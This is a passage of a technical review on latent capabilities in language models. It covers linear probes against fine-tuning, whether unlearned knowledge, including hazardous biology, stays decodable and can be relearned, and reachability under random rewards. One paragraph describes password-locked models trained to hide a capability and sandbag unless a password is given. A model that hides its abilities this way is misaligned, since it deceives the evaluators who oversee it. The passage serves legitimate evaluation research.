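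Lovering and colleagues' results are good evidence that features differ in how readily a model comes to use them during fine-tuning, but they are weaker evidence about frozen activations than they seem. Lovering and colleagues trained all the model's weights when they measured description length. Their extractability therefore measures how fast the model learns each feature alone during fine-tuning, which predicts which feature it uses when both would work. Extractability measured with a frozen model might correlate less strongly with which feature the fine-tuned model uses.

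The result mainly shows that fine-tuning can fail to elicit a capability that a model has. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature in isolation to over 99% accuracy, but they still did not use some of them when an easier feature fitted the data. In the towns example, if all the northern towns in the fine-tuning set are Scandinavian, the model may learn to answer "Yes" for Scandinavia and then get Ghent wrong, even though latitude was decodable all along and other training data would have taught the model to use it.

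A model may also represent a feature long before it favours that feature over others. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. The models learned useful linguistic features early in pretraining, but needed far more text before they favoured those features over surface cues. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that the preference for easily extracted features seen in supervised training also occurs in reinforcement learning.

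### A worse probe score and a better fine-tuned model

Work on images gives the clearest counterexample. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide 75% of an image's patches and train a network to reconstruct them. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a decoder fills in the rest. The researchers then discard the decoder and test the encoder on sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, either with a linear probe or after fine-tuning all its weights.

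Increasing the decoder from one transformer block to eight raised the probe's accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. He et al. explain that an autoencoder's last layers specialise in reconstruction. With a small decoder, the encoder has to do some of the reconstruction itself, which makes its final activations harder for a probe to read. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to the new task, so the difference almost disappears.

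They also compared their masked autoencoder with MoCo v3, a method that trains a network to give similar vectors to different views of the same image. MoCo v3 had the better linear probe, but the masked autoencoder did better once the researchers fine-tuned even part of each network. Tuning only its last block raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. Its features were useful but not yet linearly arranged, and training one block was enough to rearrange most of them.

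The studies disagree partly because they compare different things:

| Study | What differs between the cases | Does the more decodable case do better after fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Mehri and Schütze | Relations within one language model | Yes, strongly |
| Lovering and colleagues | Pairs of features within one model | Yes, but they measured extractability with trainable weights |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five encoders and damaged copies | On some tasks |
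| He and colleagues | Pretraining methods and decoder sizes | No |

Within one model, the layers, training method and usual form of the features stay the same, so differences in decodability mostly reflect how clearly the model separates the relevant classes. Between models pretrained with different methods, they may instead reflect whether the last layer represents its features linearly. Fine-tuned accuracy also hardly differed in the decoder experiment, so there was almost nothing for a probe to predict.

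The amount of training also matters. He and colleagues fine-tuned on more than a million labelled images, which can change the features a lot. When training changes them little, as in the lazy regime described earlier, a linear probe and a fine-tuned network should perform similarly. The CAD models, with 400 examples, came close to this. So a probe is most useful for forecasting what a short, light fine-tuning run will achieve. A longer run can succeed despite a low probe score, so the score cannot measure the pretraining ceiling.

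### How much of fine-tuning is a linear map

O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, offer a more direct way to see how far fine-tuning goes beyond what was linearly available. They fine-tune a model and then look for a matrix W, which they call a task matrix, that satisfies

W·h(base, layer i) ≈ h(fine-tuned, last layer)

for each training example. They find W by least squares, apply it to the base model's activations on new examples, and pass the result to the fine-tuned model's classifier.

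| Accuracy, RoBERTa-large | Linear probe, last layer | Task matrix, best layer | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference with misleading word overlap | 81.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| Type of flight enquiry | 89.3% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Type of banking enquiry | 64.3% | 83.2% | 92.0% |
| Emotion in a message | 58.9% | 66.0% | 91.4% |

The task matrix beats the probe on all seven text datasets tested with RoBERTa. But if the final classifier is linear, as in the paper's equations, a matrix followed by that classifier is itself a linear readout of the base activations, so a linear probe could in principle match it. The matrix has two advantages that have little to do with its form. It can read any layer, while the probe reads only the last, and it is trained on the fine-tuned model's whole activation vector, not just on labels.

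Results from another model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, support this explanation. This model already produces vectors meant to summarise sentences, so its last layer should suit a probe. The probe beat the task matrix on three of the seven datasets. It also beat the fine-tuned model at classifying banking enquiries, by 90.9% to 89.0%.

Almost everything fine-tuning achieved on the first two tasks in the table was linearly decodable from some layer of the base model, but for emotion, 25 points were not. The gap was similar in a vision model reading house numbers from photographs, where the task matrix scored 67.7% and the fine-tuned model 96.3%. In these cases, fine-tuning probably builds features that no linear readout of a single layer could have found. The method can't predict how large the gap will be, because it needs the fine-tuned model first.

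### Moving information to where the model reports it

Fine-tuning can also make a variable more decodable without adding knowledge of it. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained linear probes on BERT and RoBERTa to detect swapped neighbouring words, before and after fine-tuning the models to judge grammaticality. Probe accuracy in the upper six layers rose by 4.7 points in BERT and 5.4 in RoBERTa when the probes used the activation of the first token, which the fine-tuned classifier also uses. It rose by only 1.5 and 1.7 points when the probes used the average activation over all tokens.

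Much of the information was therefore already present at other tokens, and fine-tuning gathered it at the position the classifier reads. Consistent with this, the first token in RoBERTa's last three layers spread its attention over more of the sentence after fine-tuning. By contrast, fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews lowered the accuracy of the same first-token probes by 4.6 points in BERT and 7.2 in RoBERTa. The models may have lost the information, or it may only have stopped being linearly readable.

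Something similar seems to happen when models learn to report their confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks. In one, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with its uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run. In the other, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or hand it to someone else.

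The pretrained model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance. Instruction tuning and LoRA improved the match, and a linear probe could then recover the uncertainty more accurately from the activations at the point where the model reports its confidence. Changing those activations along relevant directions altered the reported confidence but mostly preserved answer accuracy. A probe at that point in the pretrained model would have underestimated how well the model could report its uncertainty after training.

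The transfer between the tasks is more informative than the improvement. Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, even though the labels were only "answer" or "delegate", with no confidence ratings. The model must therefore have connected its new confidence reports to something that both tasks share. This could be a cue to difficulty in the wording of the question, but earlier work makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) controlled for surface cues and found that, in most cases, decisions in the Delegate Game were still more closely related to the model's uncertainty than its stated confidence was.

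*Making LLMs Say What They Know* converts the outputs of linear probes on a model's activations into confidence targets, then fine-tunes the model on them with LoRA. In seven of eight models, the probes distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.88, while the models' stated confidence averaged about 95–99%. Better calibration after fine-tuning would not by itself show that the model had gained access to its own signal, because the targets also contain whatever the probe learned from its correctness labels. Training a second copy on targets from a classifier given only the question and answer text would show how much the activations contribute.

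## What happens to knowledge that training has suppressed

When a probe finds an answer that a released model does not give, researchers usually cannot check whether the model ever had that knowledge. Unlearning experiments avoid this problem by starting with a model that expresses some knowledge or skill and training it until it no longer does. Researchers then test whether a probe can still read the knowledge and whether further training restores it. If decodability predicts what fine-tuning can unlock, further training should quickly restore whatever a probe can still read.

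### Skills trained towards guessing

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, suppressed skills in Llama 2 7B by training it on random answers. They used 21 tasks with two options per question, such as judging grammaticality or answering science questions. For each task, they first fine-tuned the model on correct answers and then on randomly chosen ones. They measured the effect on new questions by

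forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after random answers) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − 0.5).

A model that falls from 90% to 60% has a ratio of 0.75, and one that falls to 50% has a ratio of 1.

The ratio varied widely between tasks. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, the model ended up guessing on new questions too. On science questions and physical common sense, it changed its answers to the training questions but still got new ones right. Training on random answers to science questions even pushed its judgements about implication towards chance, while its other science answers stayed accurate. The difficulty of a task did not predict the ratio. The model forgot less on tasks where it had been confident in its answers and where its activations varied more between questions.

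Even where the model ended up guessing, linear probes on its activations still performed the tasks reliably. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was shallow. But a probe can learn part of such a task from the labels it is trained on, as the engineering sketches showed, so its accuracy needs to be compared with that of a probe trained on a model that never had the skill.

### How outputs can match while activations differ

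Two networks can give identical outputs on every input and still differ inside. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove this with a short construction. Let W be a classifier's final matrix, h_r(x) the last activation of a network trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten, and z₀ a nonzero vector that W ignores, so that W·z₀ = 0. An unlearned network could have

h_u(x) = h_r(x) + z₀ on the forgotten items, and h_u(x) = h_r(x) on all others.

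Then W·h_u(x) = W·h_r(x) for every item, but a probe whose weights are not orthogonal to z₀ gives different outputs for h_u(x) and h_r(x) on the forgotten items. In this construction, the extra vector only marks an item as forgotten. To preserve the answers as well, the vector would have to vary with the answer.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extend the idea to language models. There, a direction has no effect on the output if moving along it raises every token's score by the same amount, because softmax cancels a common shift. Let ε measure how far a direction is from this ideal, and let μ(S) be the average position along it when the right answer is S. They prove that

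I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ(S)),

where Z is the next token the model writes and C is the text so far. They also derive a lower bound on the information in the activations that does not depend on the output matrix, so the activations can hold a lot of information while the bound for the output is close to zero.

A model computes its activations from C alone, so once C is fixed, the token it writes cannot carry any further information about S. The left side of the inequality is therefore zero even for a model that recites every answer, which makes the inequality less informative than it seems. The argument about ineffective directions still shows that training could hide a model's knowledge without erasing it, but only experiments can show whether this happens in unlearned models.

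### Decoders at every layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in models trained with various published unlearning methods. For each layer, they copied the model's output matrix and trained the copy to produce the suppressed answers from that layer's activations. They trained these decoders on 80% of the questions about the suppressed material, which covered invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, and tested them on the other 20%.

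On all three, the decoders recovered more information than the models' own answers contained. For example, one model trained to forget news articles gave 2004 as the year of a party, but the decoder at that model's layer 28 gave the right year, 2005. Several models reproduced almost none of the news text in their output, while decoders at several layers recovered a substantial part of it.

These decoders have a large capacity to learn. For the model that had read about the invented authors, a single output matrix has more than 260 million adjustable parameters. The 400 questions concern only 20 authors, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, a decoder could learn about an author from the training questions and use that knowledge to answer the test questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not compare their results with those from a model that never read the material. Making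 such a model for the invented authors would take little compute, because the original learned about them in fine-tuning and only that step would need repeating.

### A network that never saw an airplane

Yong and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on ten classes and then used seven unlearning methods to remove the airplane class. As a baseline, they also trained networks from scratch on the other nine classes. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on images from all ten classes with the original labels.

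The probe identified 98.2% of the airplanes from the original network's activations and 45.1% from those of a network retrained without airplanes, compared with 10% for guessing. The features that the retrained network had learned for birds, ships and other things also help to identify airplanes, and the probe learned the rest from its training labels. Without this baseline, a probe score of 45% on an unlearned network would look like leftover knowledge of airplanes.

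The retrained network is the right comparison because it differs from the unlearned network only in never having been trained on airplane images. The architecture, the rest of the training and the probe's labels are the same. An untrained network would be too weak a baseline because it also lacks the general features. Comparing against the original network shows how much unlearning changed, but not how much it should have changed.

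Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned several of the networks on just five airplane images and counted how many epochs (passes through those images) each network needed to recognise 90% of the airplanes in the test set. The table's first row is the retrained baseline, and the other rows are unlearning methods.

| | Airplanes right, own output | Airplanes right, probe | Epochs to 90% | Runs that reached 90% | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
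|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 44–48 | 7 of 10 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 25–35 | 3 of 3 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 15–16 | 2 of 3 | 77–78% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | not reached | 0 of 3 | – |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 4–5 | 3 of 3 | 0% |

SSD and POUR-D fit the criterion. The probe detects airplanes from their activations much better than from the retrained network's, and both relearn airplanes in fewer epochs and with less damage to the other classes. But most of the retrained networks also reached 90%, so relearning a class does not prove that an unlearned network had retained knowledge of it. The evidence is that it needs fewer epochs than a retrained network.

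Across the methods, however, probe accuracy does not predict recovery. SSD and POUR-D have the same probe accuracy, but POUR-D needed about half as many epochs to recover. Amnesiac has the highest probe accuracy in the table and never recovered. SCRUB's probe accuracy is barely above the retrained network's, yet it recovered by far the fastest. Its speed probably means little, because its accuracy on the other classes had dropped to zero, and a network can classify every airplane correctly by labeling every image an airplane.

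Yong and colleagues trained the probes for only ten epochs, and longer training might raise the retrained network's probe score of 45% and narrow the gap. The table has one probe score and at most three recovery runs per method, which is enough data to refute a strict link between decodability and recovery but not to estimate the strength of a looser one.

### A secret that returns within three steps

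Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a transformer with about 810,000 parameters on a secret sentence, which it learned to complete with probability 1.000. Editing one of the model's 32 attention heads lowered that probability to 0.00013, but a probe still separated the secret from a control text with 100% accuracy. The probe was equally accurate after each of five published unlearning methods, four of which had suppressed the secret. When they retrained edited models on the secret, its probability rose above 0.9 within one to three steps.

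Neither measurement can distinguish the models, even though decodability and recovery appear to match perfectly. The recovery test lists two steps for the unedited model, which already knew the secret, and it includes no model that had never learned it. The probe only has to detect one memorised sentence, so it can succeed by detecting the characters, which nearly any network preserves. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the probe's score is saturated by construction. They lowered it to 50% by blanking the input-layer vectors for the secret's characters, but that would defeat any probe that relies on the characters.

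In a second test, Rupa and Andy trained the edited model for fifty steps on ordinary background text, to avoid teaching it the secret. The secret's probability never exceeded 0.0026, and in a randomly initialised network it stayed below 0.016. So the secret did not return, although the probe decoded it perfectly. Other researchers they cite have restored suppressed content with harmless fine-tuning data, so this result may not hold for larger models.

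Their strongest evidence for leftover knowledge comes from a model that had memorised nine secrets. They trained a "teacher" network on the same opening words but with new random endings each time, so it had nothing to memorise. They then trained the model with the secrets to imitate the teacher, which reduced that model's probability of completing a secret from 0.98 to 0.000026. A probe tested on openings it had not seen in training still distinguished memorised openings from controls with 92.2% accuracy, compared with at most 66.1% on the teacher. Some trace of memorisation therefore survived, but the probe cannot identify the memorised endings. The recovery times also come from a different model, which had only one secret.

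The results for a pretrained model, Pythia-70M, are weaker. After four published unlearning methods, a probe for memorised passages such as software licences scored 0.857 to 0.929 at the last layer, compared with 0.929 before unlearning. Getting 12 or 13 answers right out of 14 would give the same scores. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best score from several layers, 5% of the shuffles also reached about 0.929. They also found that a probe trained on passages the model had memorised in pretraining could not detect a secret added by fine-tuning, so results for planted secrets may not apply to ordinary knowledge.

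### Hard to read but easy to restore

Representation misdirection (RMU) is an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on the forbidden material towards random targets. Reisizadeh and colleagues used decoders to recover much of the forbidden knowledge from the hidden layers of models treated this way, so RMU had apparently changed the form of the knowledge without erasing it. Linear probes do poorly on such models, according to earlier results on hazardous biology that they discuss, so a criterion based on linear probes would count the knowledge as gone.

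RMU lowered the share of correct answers about the invented authors from 26.7% to 17.4%. A short fine-tuning run on some of the suppressed material raised it back to 26.4%. The linear probe results and the recovery results come from different models and different material, so they do not show both effects in one model. Still, they suggest that a failed linear probe is poor evidence that knowledge will be hard to restore.

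The same recovery tests show that relearning can teach a model more than it originally knew. On the news articles, the original model's overlap with the true text was 56.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. One unlearning method reduced it to 13.9, and relearning then raised it to 78.9. At least part of that final score must come from the new training, and measuring how much would require giving the same training to a model that had never read the articles.

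### When relearning fails

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether it is reversible, meaning that brief fine-tuning restores the suppressed material, and by whether the model also loses material it was meant to keep. In one experiment, they trained Yi-6B with gradient ascent, which makes a model worse at predicting the suppressed text. They made 100 removal requests in a row and varied the size of the training steps.

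| Size of unlearning steps | Accuracy on suppressed text, before → after relearning | Accuracy on retained text, before → after relearning | Drift before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 |
| Slightly larger | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 |
| Ten times the smallest | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 |

The original model scored 78.9% on the suppressed text and 65.5% on the retained text. After unlearning, all three models look badly damaged, and accuracy alone barely indicates that two of them will recover almost completely. The third will not, and its drift is about twelve times larger. Drift is the distance between the original and unlearned models' activations, measured in the two directions of greatest variance and averaged over layers.

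This is good evidence that changes inside a model can predict whether suppressed knowledge is recoverable before anyone tries to recover it. But the amount of drift in the activations doesn't establish whether the knowledge is still decodable. A newly trained probe can still read activations that have moved far, while a small shift can defeat it if the shift is in the direction the probe needs. The model in the irreversible case was also badly damaged overall, since it could not relearn the retained text either.

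Xu and colleagues also looked for forgetting that is both permanent and limited to its target. They found it only when the relearning data left out the suppressed text. With a method that updates selected weights, accuracy on the suppressed text fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and training on retained text raised it only to 46.9%. In another run, accuracy fell to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it to 31.5%. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of the suppressed text restored performance.

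Whether forgetting counts as irreversible depends on what the model can learn from the relearning data. Recovery is fastest when the model is trained on the suppressed text, but it may simply be learning the material again. Slower recovery from training on other text is better evidence of leftover knowledge, although the model can also learn general features of the subject from related text.

### Whether lower decodability slows recovery

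These studies mostly measure decodability and recovery side by side. To test whether decodability affects recovery, researchers would have to vary how readable the suppressed knowledge is, keep everything else as similar as possible, and measure how fast the knowledge returns. None of the five studies does this fully. Rupa and Andy produced models with probe scores from 66% to 100%, but the recovery times they report are for other models.

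Reisizadeh and colleagues come closest. Their method, PARS, starts from an existing one called negative preference optimisation (NPO) and adds a term for the decoders:

loss = L_forget + α · L_retain − (β/n) · L_decoders.

The first two terms suppress the unwanted answers and preserve the rest. L_decoders is the total error of decoders at n layers, so training with this term makes the suppressed text harder to decode. Comparing PARS with NPO gives a rough idea of the effect of lower decodability.

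| Score on suppressed material | NPO, before → after relearning | PARS, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| News, overlap with the true text | 0.3 → 41.5 | 0.9 → 26.8 |
| News, questions about the content | 41.3 → 50.1 | 40.1 → 45.3 |
| Invented authors | 18.6 → 20.4 | 13.0 → 20.4 |

On the news articles, the model with less decodable activations regained less. On the invented authors, both models ended at the same score, and PARS regained more because it had started lower. The extra term may also make relearning harder for reasons unrelated to decodability, such as moving the weights further from their original values. Testing several values of β, with output and retained performance matched, would show whether recovery slows steadily as decodability falls. Comparison with a retrained model would show how slow recovery should be when none of the knowledge is left.

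Such an experiment would need new probes of several kinds, because training against one probe can simply reverse its answers. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to defeat a linear probe, and a newly fitted probe then misclassified every held-out passage. Swapping that probe's two answers raises its accuracy from 0% to 100%, so the 0% score does not show that the information was erased. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the accuracy a or 1 − a, whichever is larger. With only seven test passages, random guessing averages 0.656 on this measure, so results should be compared with that figure rather than with 0.5.

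Models with a deliberately hidden skill would be another good test case. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few high-quality demonstrations often restored the full capability without the password.

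## Measuring directly what training can reach

Latent capability matters mainly because later training might unlock it, so a researcher could test for it directly by training the model, instead of using a probe to predict what training would unlock. The researcher would limit training to an amount too small to teach the task from scratch, and count the capability as latent if the model then expresses it. But training can supply the skill it is meant to reveal, just as a probe can.

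### Reachability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use the term reachability for the performance that further training can attain. For a starting checkpoint θ₀ (a saved copy of the model's weights) and a budget B, they define it as

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup E[J(A_B(θ₀; U))], over all procedures A in 𝔄.

J is the score on the task, 𝔄 is the set of allowed training procedures, and U is the randomness in a training run. Reachability is the best expected score that any allowed procedure can achieve within the budget. A procedure that reaches 90% in half its runs and stays at 10% in the other half has an expected score of 50%.

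The definition depends on 𝔄 as much as usable information depends on the family V. If 𝔄 includes a procedure that overwrites the weights with those of a finished model, every checkpoint can reach the finished model's score, just as a readout that contains a calculator can do arithmetic that the model didn't do.

### Rewards decided by coin flips

Mao and colleagues wanted a procedure whose feedback could not teach the model the task. In their version of reinforcement learning, the model writes four responses to each problem, and a fair coin flip determines whether each response gets a reward of 1 or 0, regardless of whether the response is correct. The update makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.

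Let R be the reward, C the correctness of the response, X the problem and H the training so far. Then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0.

The whole run is free of information about which answers are correct, because no step uses the answer key. Two runs with the same coin flips and sampling randomness but different answer keys would produce the same responses, make the same updates and end with the same weights. Any gain must come from something other than feedback about right answers, such as the prompts, which ask the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning.

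Correctness information can still enter when researchers choose among finished runs. Picking the best of eight runs by test score conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but at one checkpoint that would be enough to pick a run that ended at 77.5% over one that ended at 2.5%. Mao and colleagues also used scores from earlier runs when choosing the learning rate.

### Two checkpoints at 3.5%

They applied the test to public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, a later phase on a more selective mixture of text. The task was to solve generated arithmetic word problems, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each run trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for 500 updates. At each checkpoint, four runs used correct rewards and eight used random ones.

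| Checkpoint, by tokens read | Accuracy before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Pretraining, 462 billion | 3.5% | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5% | +27.6 | −0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion more | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |
| Mid-training, 13 billion more | 19.0% | +80.4 | −11.8 |

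Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages. A "dormant" checkpoint, such as the one at 34 billion tokens, gains little from either correct or random rewards. A "receptive" checkpoint, such as the last one from pretraining, gains from correct rewards but little from random ones. An "autodidactic" checkpoint, such as the first one from mid-training, gains from both.

The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens have the same accuracy, but the best run with correct rewards reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% from the later one. Even the worst run from the later checkpoint, at 16.5%, beat the best from the earlier one. The checkpoints therefore differed in a way that affected training but did not show up in their current accuracy.

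It is less clear that the difference was a latent skill. The two checkpoints differed only after training that identified correct answers, not after training with random rewards, and training on correct answers can add new skills. The later checkpoint may already have known more arithmetic, or it may just have learned it faster. The earlier checkpoint did not learn everything slowly, since correct rewards raised its accuracy on questions about invented facts stated in the prompt from 3.0% to about 97%.

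Mao and colleagues also picked the pair after seeing the results, and the sample is small. With four runs each, their test could not have given a p-value below 0.125, whatever the outcome. Reachability also does not rise steadily afterwards. Three of the four runs from the checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens ended above 55%, while all four from the checkpoint at 1,469 billion ended below 20%.

Mao and colleagues report no probe accuracy for any checkpoint, so their study cannot show whether a probe would have told these two apart.

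### How random updates can help

For a fixed set of responses, swapping every 0 and 1 reverses the update, so the possible updates average to zero. Individual updates still move the weights. For a group of G responses to prompt x, the gradient ĝ satisfies

E[ĝ] = 0 and Cov(ĝ) = (a/G) · F(θ; x), with a = 1 − 2^(1−G).

F describes how strongly the probabilities of the model's own responses change as the weights move in each direction. Under random rewards, the weights therefore follow a random walk, with the largest steps in the directions that most affect responses to that prompt. Some of these walks end at weights with which the model does arithmetic well. The formula is only a guide, because the optimiser rescales the gradients and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

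An experiment by Mao and colleagues supports the idea that the prompt influences the direction of the walk. They started from the last mid-training checkpoint, which had an accuracy of 20.5%, and replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy changed by more than ten points in 16 of 32 runs, and the best run reached 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run changed by that much. The instruction made large changes more common in both directions, however, and mean accuracy after training with it was 17.5%, slightly below the starting point.

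The responses the model trains on do not explain everything either. Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on identical responses with identical random rewards. With one set of responses, the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. The gains varied so much that neither difference was significant in the planned tests, though the mid-training checkpoint did change more.

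### An unstable third stage

Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The average over all 12 is about 3.7 points, slightly less than the 4.3 that Mao and colleagues call weak at the end of pretraining. The average is low partly because a model scoring 20% can fall further than one scoring 2.5%. Still, reachability is an expectation, and by that standard most mid-training checkpoints are not autodidactic under this procedure.

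The luckiest runs do better when they start from mid-training checkpoints. Of 96 such runs with random rewards, 15 ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of 200 from pretraining checkpoints. Another 20 reached that level at an intermediate test and then lost it because the random rewards continued. Mid-training also included similar worked problems, so it may have taught the skill that some runs then brought out by chance.

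A check with supervised fine-tuning gives limited support for the order of the stages. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints either on full worked answers or on versions with every number in the question and solution masked. The masked versions show how a solution is laid out but not what it calculates. Training on full answers became effective at earlier checkpoints than training on masked ones, much as correct rewards became effective before random ones. The comparison uses best scores read off an earlier figure and doesn't include results for individual runs, so it supports the order of the stages but not the size of the effects.

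### Learning to stop after the answer

Some of the gains may have little to do with arithmetic. Some checkpoints answer the question and then write a new one, and the scorer may take its number from the wrong part of the output. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the next question, the last pretraining checkpoint got 41.5% right before any training with rewards, instead of 2.5%. About half of its 79.5-point gain from correct rewards could come from learning to stop after the answer.

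The first mid-training checkpoint scored only 14.5% under the same rule, which reversed the order of the two. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens have no such score. They may already have differed in arithmetic before training. If so, better scoring of their answers would have revealed the difference without a probe or a training run.

The opposite problem affects the 15 high-scoring runs with random rewards. When the scorer accepted only answers in the requested format, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 of them fell to zero. Some of the rejected answers were correct. For example, one model worked out that a customer gets $60 in change but left out the required marker.

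### Training ten parameters

Another way to stop training from teaching the task is to limit how much it can store. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a readout with limited capacity and trains only a few randomly chosen parameters. Success is the share of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model that this recovers:

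recovery = (score with k parameters − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score).

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovers up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits recovery against the number of trained parameters. The pattern holds across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

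The update's ten 16-bit parameters hold 160 bits, too few to store separate answers for 800 unrelated towns. Measured by parameter count, the update has far less capacity than a linear probe on 4,096-dimensional activations, which has 4,097 parameters. If the update fixes half the errors on new questions, the model must already have been doing most of the computation needed to answer them correctly.

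But closing half of the gap may not mean recovering half of the skill. Training a few parameters could correct a preference for one answer, as a single threshold did in the earlier logic task, or teach the model the expected format. The more interesting skill may be in the part of the gap that takes thousands of parameters to close, and an update that large has about as much capacity as a linear probe. The curve is also smooth, with no obvious point where training stops bringing out a skill and starts teaching it.

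Training a small number of parameters can work even for networks with no pretraining, so parameter counts need a baseline. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) starts from random weights and trains a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map turns into changes to all the weights. For a small vision transformer with 1.8 million parameters, training switches sharply from failure to success as the list gets longer. With one kind of map, the list must be about five times as long for 100 image classes as for 10. A small count is therefore evidence of latent capability only if an untrained copy of the same network, given the same data, needs many more parameters.

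### Counting the bits learned from labels

The labels themselves can also provide a measure. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt the online codelength that Voita and Titov used for probes. The learner is now the model being fine-tuned, and the score subtracts whatever remains unpredictable at the end:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

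Here ℓ is the model's loss on example i before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. EDL (excess description length) estimates how many bits of generalisable information the model learned from the labels.

Suppose two models train on the same 800 towns and both end with a loss of 0.2 bits per new town. Model A has a loss of 1 bit on each of the first 10 towns and 0.2 on the rest, so its EDL is 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. Model B has a loss of 1 bit per town for the first 100, 0.8 for the next 100, 0.5 for the next 200 and 0.2 after that, so its EDL is 80 + 60 + 60 = 200 bits. B took 25 times as much information from the labels to reach the same final loss. If the labels are coin flips, a model that doesn't overfit has a loss of about 1 bit per label throughout, so its EDL is near zero.

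*Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases takes only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

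A low EDL does not prove that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule. A model that is good at learning could therefore pick up a simple new rule almost at once, just as a probe quickly learns to recognise even numbers. They also show that learning the answer format has an early effect distinct from that of acquiring a capability, so the first few bits may concern only the format.

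### With a large enough budget, every skill is latent

Training has the same capacity problem as probes, because enough examples and adjustable parameters can teach almost any task. Li and Liu note that good demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would not have produced by itself. Decision trees learned much of the engineering task from only 400 labelled pairs of shapes. A training result can therefore show that a skill is latent only relative to a training budget, just as a probe can show that it is decodable only relative to a family of readouts.

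*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) shows how much the amount of training data matters. Its method needs no correct labels. It feeds a model's own predictions back as worked examples, enforces logical consistency between them, and fine-tunes on the results. With about 2,000 training examples, this recovers 91–99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on correct labels. With about 30,000, it falls further behind because correct labels continue to improve the model. The post suggests that larger runs teach the model something new. If so, nearly all of the improvement at 2,000 examples was latent, but some of the improvement at 30,000 was not. The datasets favoured this method, though, because their answers were roughly balanced and no feature was more prominent than the truth.

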